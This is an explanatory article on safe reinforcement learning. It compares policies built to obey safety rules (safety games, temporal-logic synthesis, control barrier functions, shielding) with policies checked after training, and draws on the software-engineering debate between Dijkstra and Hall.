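# Safety built into a policy and safety checked after training: which deserves more trust?

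## What is the difference between building safety in and checking for it afterwards?

A policy is the rule an automated agent, such as a thermostat or a self-driving car, uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Engineers who need a safe policy have broadly two options. They can write down a safety rule first and construct the policy so that it cannot break that rule, or they can train a policy to do its job well and check its safety afterwards. Some researchers argue that the constructed policy is intrinsically safer and so deserves more trust. Whether they are right depends on what each method achieves and on what "trust" means.

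### The basic concepts

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a delivery drone as an example. The drone crosses a city laid out as a grid, where some cells contain buildings and a southwest wind can push it off course. Its position is its state, and its actions are flying north, east, south or west. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The drone might earn reward for reaching its target and lose a little for every step it takes.

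The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π assigns each state a probability for each action, and training looks for the π with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

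The function T is the environment model, which describes mathematically how the world responds to the drone's actions. For example, in one cell beside a building, flying north takes the drone to a free cell with probability p and into the wall with probability 1 − p. Engineers can use these probabilities to work out how likely a crash is. They can also drop the probabilities and assume that the worst possible gust may always occur. A policy that stays safe under this assumption never crashes, provided the model includes everything the real wind can do.

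A reward is a poor way to state a prohibition, because training trades one goal off against another. When Koenighofer and colleagues trained the drone in wind with no protection, it settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building, even though crashes reduced its reward. A specification instead states precisely which behaviour the designers allow. Most of the work on safe policies concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any breach shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because anyone can check the flight record after 30 minutes to see whether the drone arrived. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, which no finite record can refute.

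Safety is hard because danger often begins well before the accident. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already travelling too fast to brake in time. It hasn't crashed yet, but every action left to it ends in a collision. The safe region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid every unsafe state forever, whatever the modelled environment does. A policy has to stay inside this region, because blocking only the last action before a crash is too late.

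### When the safety rule comes in

The methods differ in the moment at which the safety rule starts to shape or judge the policy.

| Method | When the rule comes in | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis | Before any policy exists | Proof, within the environment model |
| Learning behind a shield | At every action, in training and in use | Proof or statistical bound, depending on the model |
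| Training with soft constraints | In the training objective | Observations |
| Generate, check and regenerate | Between rounds of training | Proof if the loop succeeds |
| Verification after training | On the finished policy | Proof, counterexample, statistical bound or no verdict |
| Testing after training | On the finished policy | Observations, or a statistical bound if the tests are a random sample |

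In full synthesis, an algorithm computes a policy from a specification and an environment model, typically by solving a game against the environment. The construction itself proves that the policy meets the specification in that model.

Engineers compute a shield from the same two ingredients and place it around a learning agent to block or replace unsafe actions. The guarantee covers the filtered policy, which is the learned policy together with its shield, but not the learned policy alone. Its strength depends on how much the engineers know about the environment. *RECREG* (2026), for example, is a shielding method with three modes. When the transition probabilities are fully known, it guarantees safety from the beginning of training. When it has to estimate them from data, the safety guarantee is statistical. With no model at all, it guarantees only convergence.

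Soft constraints also act during training, but they only discourage bad behaviour. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, described by Kushwaha and Biron (2025) in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. It adds a cost alongside the reward, and training seeks the most rewarding policy whose expected cost stays within a limit. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per flight, a policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred satisfies the constraint. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods let the agent explore every action, safe or not, and usually converge to a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee. They also need no explicit model of the environment, which is an advantage where mistakes do little damage.

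Some methods alternate between training and checking. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a program trains a candidate, a verifier searches for a counterexample (a concrete state or run in which the candidate breaks the specification), and the program adds any counterexample to the training data and trains again. This loop may never produce a candidate that passes. The procedure in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) stops at a preset time limit, and the run then counts as a failure. Retraining also changes the policy everywhere, so it can introduce new failures while it removes old ones. Kresse and colleagues therefore repair the controller locally. They trace a failed proof back to the decisions that caused it, change the action only there, and verify again.

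Verification after training starts from a finished policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that examine a single decision over a range of inputs from methods that follow the policy and its environment through whole runs. The single-decision methods are much more mature. They can show that the drone never flies forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, but not that a hundred sensible decisions in a row keep it safe. Many verifiers also use an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot. If that set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it does contain one, the policy may be unsafe, or the unsafe state may be one the system cannot reach, and the result does not show which.

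Testing means running the policy and observing what happens. A handful of successful runs shows only that the policy worked in those runs. If the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use, n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 flights without a crash support a bound of roughly one crash per thousand flights. ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer (2016), in *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification*, describe a systematic version called statistical model checking, which samples simulations until there is enough evidence.

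A safety method applied earlier is not necessarily stronger. Soft constraints influence the policy from the start of training but provide no proof that it is safe, while verification begins after training and can produce a full proof. The claim that built-in safety is superior therefore has to rest on hard constraints, which the policy cannot break within the model, rather than on starting early.

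### The argument for building safety in

Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A policy drawn only from rule-obeying behaviour cannot leave it.
2. Free training can leave rare failures that later checks miss.
3. A builder can choose a form of policy that is easy to prove safe, whereas a checker must take what training produced.
4. Therefore a policy built under safety constraints deserves more trust than one trained freely and checked afterwards.

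The claim about rule-obeying behaviour is close to a theorem, and Krasowski and colleagues prove it by induction. The agent starts in a state that offers at least one provably safe action. By definition, such an action leads only to safe states that also offer a provably safe action, so the agent can keep choosing one until the run ends. The proof needs a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and the method does not apply without one.

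Building safety in also requires a restriction on the actions themselves, because training only on good examples is not enough. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two robot policies on demonstrations that all stayed within certain position limits, then measured how often the robots stayed within them too. Across four manipulation tasks, the average step safety rate was 51% for one policy and 23% for the other. The test was harsh, since the limits were the extreme values in the demonstrations and even a slight overshoot counted as a breach. Still, the results show that a policy trained to imitate safe behaviour can behave unsafely.

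The possibility of rare failures is a strong argument against relying on testing, but a weaker one against relying on proof. Marzari and colleagues observe that neural-network policies can misbehave under rare conditions, and that a policy may be robust at every step and still drift into an accident as small errors compound. Trial runs can miss both problems, and a verifier that checks one decision at a time can miss the slow drift. A completed proof over whole runs would catch both, as long as the model it uses is right. Someone who favors building safety in must then argue that such a proof is hard to obtain.

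Two policies can be equally safe but differ greatly in how easily anyone can show it. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained policies for a simple wheeled vehicle with and without a strong incentive to keep the verifier's bounds tight. The vehicles behaved almost identically, but a fast verifier produced much tighter bounds for the policy trained with the incentive. Verification is harder still for large robot policies. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, reports that reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can get into, does not scale easily to them, so failure analysis relies heavily on testing.

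People who check for safety after training can also choose a provable form for their policy. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair learn by ordinary gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, but correspond exactly to a Boolean circuit that a verifier can handle. Someone who trains freely but plans for verification can get much of the same benefit as someone who builds safety in. I would put the premise more narrowly than its supporters do. Planning for the proof helps, and building safety in requires that planning.

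The argument as a whole faces two objections. First, the specification may be incomplete. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", as Koenighofer and colleagues say, but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise says that the quality of the specification limits what built-in constraints can cover. Second, the policy may meet a situation its model does not contain. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the construction does not keep the agent away from it.

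### The same dispute in software engineering

Programmers argued about this half a century before anyone argued about it for learned policies. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra started the argument with *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968). Others had asked how to prove that a given program meets its specification, but Dijkstra asked how to derive such a program from the specification.

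Dijkstra's example has two processes that share a buffer. A producer puts portions of data in, and a consumer takes them out but must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a counter n for the number of portions, which turned the requirement into n ≥ 0. Only removing a portion can violate this, and only when n < 1 beforehand, so the program has to postpone removal until n ≥ 1. He then wrote the rest of the program around this condition. The premise about provable form is illustrated by his passing remark that a person who received the finished text would have to read all of it to make sure that nothing else altered n, whereas the builder knew this from how the program was developed.

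On rare failures, Dijkstra (1972) argued in *The Humble Programmer* that testing can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He recommended developing the proof and the program together, because he thought that writing the program first and proving it later would only add to the programmer's burden. He also argued that programmers should confine themselves to programs they can keep under intellectual control.

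In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, the engineer Anthony Hall (2007) argued for building software correctly rather than relying on later analysis, because showing that a well-built program is correct is far easier than finding the many flaws in a bad one. He reported 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code for a project that the firm Praxis built this way, compared with averages of 1.05 for organisations at the top of a standard five-level scale of software maturity and 7.50 for those at the bottom. Because this compares one firm's project with industry averages, the team's skill and the type of software may explain part of the gap.

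Hall called proof "no more a guarantee of correctness than testing", and credited the low defect rates to a process of precise specification, early analysis and simple design. Hall (2008), in *Software Verification and Software Engineering*, gave the example of a smart card. Even if its makers proved the encryption secure, Paul Kocher could read the key by measuring the card's power consumption, because the proof depended on an unwritten assumption that nobody would do so. Richard Bornat objected from the audience that one could have dismissed compilers in the same way, since they did not solve the problem of design either, yet they had helped enormously.

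The two camps have since moved closer, and ter Beek and colleagues collected several attempts to combine them. In *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification*, Runge, Thüm and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches with programmers. It is less clear how much of this applies to learned policies. Dijkstra's builder understands every step of the program, and Hall's method depends on people thinking carefully at each stage, but nobody writes a neural network step by step. The analogy fits full synthesis fairly well, but in a shielded policy it fits only the shield, not the network inside.

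### Three meanings of "more trustworthy"

Hall's defect rates and Dijkstra's derivation support different claims, and the dispute about policies mixes the same claims together. Calling one policy more trustworthy than another may mean that someone has proved a stronger theorem about it, that it is less likely to cause harm, or that people have better grounds for confidence in it relative to the effort they spent.

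A safety theorem about a policy guarantees that, from every starting state in some set and for every response the environment model permits, the policy reaches no unsafe state within some number of steps. The theorem is stronger if it covers more starting states, more responses, a longer horizon or more kinds of harm. It does not refer to how the policy was produced. If synthesis and unconstrained training produced the same policy, and a verifier proved the trained copy safe under the same model, both copies would have the same theorem. Building safety in therefore has an advantage in this sense only where it yields a theorem that verification after training cannot.

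The chance of harm is a different quantity. Say that the assumptions hold when the real environment stays within the model and the specification covers the harm in question. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(harm | assumptions fail) × P(assumptions fail).

An absolute proof eliminates the risk of harm when its assumptions hold but doesn't change the risk when they fail. In an invented example, the assumptions fail on one mission in 1,000, and a proved policy then does harm half the time, which comes to 5 harmful missions in 10,000. An unproved policy does harm on one mission in 100,000 when the assumptions hold but only a tenth of the time when they fail, for a total of about 1.1 in 10,000. With some other numbers the proved policy would be safer, and the theorem alone is not enough to determine which numbers are right.

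Hall cared mostly about grounds for belief per unit of effort, and the case for construction looks strongest here. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, reports that training directly against the verifier's bounds gave a quadrotor model that was five times faster to verify than one from a counterexample loop. Shielding can also save effort, because engineers can verify a simple backup policy, such as a linear controller, and leave the complicated learned one unverified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out that this works because the backup takes over near the edge of the safe region. Shielding saves effort overall only if the environment model was easy to obtain, and for a drone in a real city, with wind and other aircraft, the model may well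 take the most work.

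## How is a policy constructed so that it provably obeys a rule?

The most direct way to construct a safe policy is to work backwards from the states the rule forbids. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent could no longer avoid them, then allows the policy any action that keeps the agent out of both sets of states. This calculation is exact when the world has a finite number of states. Richer rules, continuous motion and large systems need other methods, some of which give weaker guarantees.

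### Solving a safety game

The calculation treats control as a game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the responses that the model permits, and the two choices together determine the next state. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state and wins if it never does. For the drone, the opponent is the worst wind that the model permits. The algorithm runs as follows:

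1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state if, for every action the agent could take there, the environment has some response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass marks nothing new.

The states still unmarked at the end form the safe region. In each of them, the policy may take any action that leads to another unmarked state under every possible response.

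For example, a cart rolling towards a wall is d cells away and has speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 to a new speed v′, then moves v′ cells. It crashes if d − v′ is below 0, so stopping at the wall, with d = 0, is fine. Only the choice of speed affects what happens, so the algorithm marks a state when every available speed leads to a crash or to a marked state.

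Take a cart at speed 3, the maximum. It can only hold that speed or slow to 2.

- **First pass.** At d = 0 and d = 1, even a move of two cells ends in a crash, so the algorithm marks both states. It also marks d = 0 at speed 2, because the slowest move available there is one cell.
- **Second pass.** At d = 2, holding speed 3 causes a crash. Slowing to 2 brings the cart to d = 0 at speed 2, which the first pass marked, so the algorithm marks d = 2 as well. At d = 3, the cart can slow to 2 and reach d = 1, slow to 1 and reach d = 0, and then stop. That state stays unmarked.
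- **Third pass.** Nothing changes, and the algorithm stops.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | marked in pass 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | marked in pass 1 | marked in pass 1 | marked in pass 2 | safe |

A formula gives the same result. A cart that moves at speed v′ and then brakes as hard as it can covers v′ + (v′ − 1) + … + 1 = v′(v′ + 1)/2 cells before it stops. The policy may therefore choose speed v′ exactly when d is at least v′(v′ + 1)/2, which is 0, 1, 3 and 6 cells for speeds 0 to 3. At d = 4 and v = 2, the cart may brake to 1 or hold 2, but it may not accelerate to 3. Accelerating would leave it one cell from the wall at speed 3, and it would crash on the next move.

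Giving the environment a choice shrinks the safe region. Suppose the floor may be wet, so that a moving cart sometimes slides one cell further. Each moving step while braking can now use an extra cell, so speed v′ needs v′(v′ + 1)/2 + v′ cells. At d = 4 and v = 2, holding speed needs 5 cells, so the cart has to brake. This holds even if the floor is almost always dry, because the game doesn't include probabilities.

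The agent can always stay in the safe region, which consists of the states the algorithm left unmarked. If the environment could respond to every action in one of these states by moving to a marked state, the last pass would have marked that state too, but the last pass marked nothing. So every unmarked state has at least one action that leads only to unmarked states, whatever the environment does, and the agent can stay in the region by choosing such an action at every step. The region is also as large as possible, because the environment can force an accident within k steps from any state marked in pass k, so no policy could be safe there.

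*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the result for games on graphs in general, where the marked set is called the "attractor". Computing it takes time proportional to the number of possible moves in the game, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 values each already give 10²⁰ states. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current tools for computing shields can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. They recommend leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, which can make the model much smaller.

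### Synthesis from temporal logic

A cart that never moves obeys the safety rule, so to get a useful policy, the designer must also state what the cart should achieve. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe infinite runs. G p means that p holds at every step, F p that p holds now or at some later step, X p that p holds at the next step, and GF p that p holds infinitely often. The formula G(d ≥ 0) ∧ F(d = 0) requires the cart never to crash and to reach the wall at some point.

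Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. Client 1 sends a request r₁ and waits for a grant g₁, and client 2 does the same with r₂ and g₂. In temporal logic, the specification has three parts:

- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): the arbiter never grants both clients at once.
- G(r₁ → F g₁): every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant.
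- G(r₂ → F g₂): every request from client 2 eventually gets a grant.

A synthesis tool turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the policy's unmet obligations, such as an unanswered request. The automaton defines a game in which the environment chooses the requests and the system chooses the grants. If the system has a winning strategy, that strategy is the policy, and it needs only finite memory. For the arbiter, one winning strategy ignores the requests and grants the resource to each client in turn. Finkbeiner points out that this satisfies the specification, which allows grants without a preceding request.

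If the system has no winning strategy, the specification is unrealisable, which means no policy can satisfy it against every behaviour the environment model permits. For example, "never crash" is unrealisable for a cart that starts two cells from the wall at speed 3. A formula can be unrealisable even if many runs satisfy it. G(g ↔ X r) requires the system to give a grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. A system might do this by chance for a while, but no policy can guarantee it, because the environment can base its next request on whether the system gave a grant. An unrealisable verdict comes with a strategy by which the environment can make any policy violate the specification. Engineers can study this strategy to decide whether to relax the rule or assume more about the environment.

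Solving the general problem takes a great deal of computation. The logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of it in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber showed in 1969 that an algorithm could solve it in principle, but the time their method needed grew faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Temporal logic reduced this to doubly exponential time, or roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ in the worst case for a formula of length n. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that no algorithm can do better in general. They also found that the problem becomes undecidable when even two components each see only part of the inputs, so no algorithm could settle every case for a pair of drones that can't see each other's sensors.

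Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case. *SemML 2.0* (2026) compares synthesis tools on 1,585 problems from the field's annual competition. Every tool solved the same 924 problems in under ten seconds, but no tool solved any of another 128 within half an hour.

Restricting the form of the specification also lowers the cost. In Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the restricted form is called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, and its core is

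(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

If the environment keeps doing each of the m things that the designer assumes, the system must keep doing each of the n things that the designer wants. Designers can add starting conditions and safety rules on both sides. Solving the game takes on the order of m·n·N² steps, where N is the number of states and each step computes the predecessors of a whole set of states. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) states that restricting specifications to this form reduces the complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables. Some specifications don't fit this form, but Bloem and colleagues still used it to synthesise the arbiter of a bus that industry uses to connect the parts of a chip.

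A policy can satisfy a specification of the form "assumption → guarantee" by making the assumption fail, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false. For example, a robot might be required to keep delivering parcels on the assumption that a door keeps opening. If the robot can park against the door and hold it shut, it can satisfy the specification without delivering anything.

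Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, studied failures of this general sort in robot software. Their tool synthesises supervisors, which decide what a robot should do next when an action such as planning a path succeeds or fails. They compared different ways of writing the specifications on tasks that included a simulated logistics robot and a small quadcopter. With one way of describing retries of failed actions, the solver could return a supervisor that formally met its specification but entered a loop from which it could never reach the goal. They therefore added an auditor that searches each finished supervisor for such loops, and for deadlocks, before the robot runs it. Needing this audit means the method falls short of the ideal, in which construction alone would guarantee everything. The safety rules are better protected than the goals. In the version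 of the game their solver uses, the supervisor must keep its safety rules as long as the environment has kept its own, even if an assumption about progress later fails.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A real cart's distance and speed vary continuously. An engineer could divide them into a fine grid, but the number of states would soon be too large, and the model would have to account for everything that can happen between grid points. A control barrier function h defines the region to stay in without a grid. It assigns a safety margin h(x) to every state x. The region consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and it must contain no unsafe state.

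Suppose the system changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, such as how hard the cart brakes. Then h is a control barrier function if, for every state in the region, some available u satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The α on the right is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, commonly α(h) = γh for some positive γ. The inequality lets the margin shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left, and not at all once it reaches zero. With α(h) = γh, a margin that starts at h₀ is at least h₀e^(−γt) after time t, so it never becomes negative.

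For a cart that can brake or accelerate at a rate of up to b, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), and a natural margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2b).

The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so the margin changes at rate −v − vu/b. Under full braking, u = −b, this rate is zero, so full braking always satisfies the inequality. For a moving cart, the inequality can be rearranged as u ≤ b(γh/v − 1). With b = 1 and γ = 1, a cart at d = 4 and v = 2 has a margin of 2 and must keep u ≤ 0. It may hold its speed or brake but not accelerate, just like the cart on the grid. A larger γ would let it accelerate here and brake harder later.

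Choosing h is the hard part. Setting h = d fails because its rate of change is −v, which braking can't alter at that instant, so a fast cart near the wall has no action that satisfies the inequality. The stopping-distance formula works because it already gives the result that the backward iteration had to compute. For a walking robot, nobody can just write down such a formula. Once somebody has found h, the policy is easy to run, because the inequality is linear in u and a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one originally proposed.

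### Guessing a policy and checking it

When neither a grid nor a formula is practical, engineers can use counterexample-guided synthesis, the loop of guessing a policy, checking it and trying again. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) start with a normally trained neural network, which they consider too complicated to verify over unlimited time. They then build a much simpler program that imitates the network and prove that the program is safe.

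One example is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright, with a state made up of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The designer supplies a template, action = θ₁η + θ₂ω, and a search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ until the program behaves much like the network on simulated runs, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states. The search produced action = −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls.

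The verifier then looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and that the program never leaves. It searches for a polynomial E that satisfies three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

A run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the run can't reach an unsafe state, where E is positive. E is a barrier function with its sign reversed, and the requirement that it never rise is stricter than the control version, which lets the margin shrink a little during a run.

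If the verifier finds no such E, the program may still be safe, because the search covers only polynomials up to a chosen degree. The algorithm then fits a new program on a smaller set of starting states, half as wide. When a proof succeeds, it stores the program with its invariant and looks for a starting state that no stored invariant covers. If it finds one, the next attempt begins around this counterexample. For an oscillator with two variables, the first program was action = 0.39x − 1.41y, and its invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The invariant of a second program, action = 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states. The finished policy checks which invariant contains the current state and uses the matching program. Like other such loops, this one is not guaranteed to end, but it succeeded on every benchmark that Zhu and colleagues tried.

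Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 benchmarks with between 2 and 18 variables, including a quadcopter, lane keeping and lines of cars driving close together. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. In 1,000 simulated runs of each benchmark, the networks alone never broke the safety rule on seven benchmarks, but broke it between 8 and 371 times on each of the other eight. The verified program prevented all of these failures by overriding the network whenever its next move would leave the invariant. The checks increased running time by between 2.03% and 21.31%, and by less than 10% on all but one benchmark.

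The programs were not good replacements for the networks, however, because on their own they took longer to settle the system on every benchmark, and more than three times as long on the self-driving one. Whether a proof finished within two hours also depended on the degree of polynomial the designer chose. For the pendulum, degree 2 was too simple to yield a proof in that time, while degree 4 took 23 seconds. For a line of eight cars, degree 8 was too complex to finish in time.

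Ordinary training helped with the construction by finding good behaviour that a simpler program could imitate, so the proof only had to cover the simpler program. When Zhu and colleagues limited the force that the motor could apply to the pendulum, they tried many times to train a linear program directly and failed. Imitating the neural network quickly produced a linear program that worked.

Two of the same researchers, Xiong and Jagannathan, later dropped the imitation step in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argue that imitation works poorly when the network is trained for goals that have little to do with safety. Instead, they generate a family of linear controllers with a standard method from control theory, then search for a schedule that switches between them and keeps the system safe at every step up to a fixed horizon. This worked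 on systems with more than 800 dimensions. The method handles only linear dynamics directly, so an engineer must approximate nonlinear dynamics with a linear model and treat the error as noise.

More recent work keeps the loop but weakens the check. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, observe that barrier functions usually require explicit equations of motion and a certificate that somebody works out by hand. Their method needs only a simulator, and it constructs a neural network directly:

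1. Draw a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances.
2. Search for a network that breaks no safety rule in these scenarios and earns as much reward as possible in the worst of them. The search, an evolution strategy, makes random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that score well.
3. Test the network on new random scenarios. If it breaks a rule or earns clearly less than its worst score so far, add the failed scenarios to the set and return to step 2.
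4. Stop when a long enough series of tests produces no failure.

The result is a statistical certificate that, with 99% confidence, the network fails in at most 1% of scenarios. Curcio and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. On the hardest task, a humanoid, they certified a minimum reward of 12,240, higher than the 11,888 averaged by the best conventionally trained policy in their comparison. On a four-legged robot, they certified a minimum of 6,505, while the best conventional policy averaged 10,133. They also ran the same safety test on 25 publicly available policies, and only 6 passed. This supports the claim that ordinary training leaves failures behind, although those policies had not been trained to pass such a test.

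The certificate is much weaker than an invariant. Curcio and colleagues write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, but the certificate only rules out a failure rate above 1%. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day could fall once a day and still be within that limit. Training also takes a lot of computation. The humanoid took nearly 17 hours on as many as 1,000 processors, about 10,900 processor-hours in total, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card for the conventional methods.

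Two later papers bring the same loop closer to use on real machines. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) applies it to policies that must move from a simulator to a physical robot. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies it to very small networks. According to that paper, evolution strategies suit fast control because they score whole runs, whereas reinforcement learning struggles when a robot acts so often that one state hardly differs from the next.

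A language model can also make the guess, with an exact proof as the check. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model reads a temporal-logic specification and writes a circuit for it. A model checker, which is a program that examines every possible run of the circuit, then either proves the circuit correct or returns a run that breaks the specification. The language model uses that run to repair its design. If no circuit can satisfy the specification, the language model must instead produce a strategy for choosing inputs that forces any circuit to break it, and the model checker verifies that strategy in the same way.

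With GPT-5.5 as the language model, this method solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples. The best conventional tool solved 1,297. The comparison doesn't equalise computing power, since the conventional tools were limited to an hour and a fixed amount of memory per problem. But it shows that guessing and checking can now outperform algorithms that derive the policy step by step from the specification.

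Confidence in such a circuit comes entirely from checking the finished product, so the loop is only as reliable as its checker. *Natural Synthesis* also covers circuits meant to work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve or verify in general. For these circuits, the model checker could examine only particular numbers of clients, so there was no proof that they work for other numbers.

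## How can a policy be kept from unsafe actions while it learns?

Solving a safety game often leaves several permitted actions in a state. Shielding restricts the agent to these actions and lets a learning algorithm find out which of them earns the most reward. This matters most during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do. A drone in a simulator can learn to avoid walls by hitting them a few hundred times, but a real drone cannot. A shield prevents these collisions from the first flight if its environment model is right.

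In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Roderick Bloem and three colleagues proposed shields to enforce safety rules on reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, then placed a shield around a learning agent. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer published a similar idea, "justified speculative control", which they reached independently, according to Koenighofer and colleagues. They worked with continuous motion and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, instead of solving a game over a finite set of states.

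Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and learns to save energy without a model of how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before the agent may close it, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. Between these levels, the agent can experiment to learn how the water level affects energy use. The game used to compute this shield has only 602 states and does not model the heater.

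### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Training behind a pre-shield is like training in a Markov decision process that has no unsafe actions, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges here. The practical difficulty is that the algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions that changes from state to state. Some common algorithms have versions that do, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which several of the experiments below use.

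A post-shield works with any agent, even a finished policy that nobody can retrain, but it complicates learning. Suppose the drone proposes to fly north, the shield sends it east instead, and the drone then earns a reward. Training should credit the reward to flying east, but it is less obvious what it should record for flying north. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- **Punish the proposal.** The agent learns that flying north is a bad idea here, without ever hitting the wall.
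- **Give the proposal the same reward.** The agent has no reason to stop proposing north, since the shield always turns it into something safe.

Neither option guarantees that the policy will be safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward only to the action that the shield carried out, because otherwise the agent learns a false link between actions and rewards. They also warn that frequently replacing the agent's actions can slow exploration.

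The agent can reduce this interference by proposing a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a grid of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and wasn't punished for unsafe proposals found the best route. Agents that proposed a single action, or that were punished, found worse routes. The result shows that punishing blocked proposals can lower performance without making the filtered policy any safer, though one small grid is too little evidence to decide how to train behind a shield.

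### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. In gusty wind, this may leave a drone with no useful route, or no allowed action at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed shields that tolerate a small risk.

Such a shield needs the lowest risk that the agent could achieve from each state. Let pₕ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s if the agent behaves as cautiously as possible. This probability is 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, p₀(s) = 0, and for longer horizons

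pₕ(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · pₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In the version that Koenighofer and colleagues describe, the shield allows action a in state s if

Σ T(s, a, s′) · pₕ₋₁(s′) ≤ ε.

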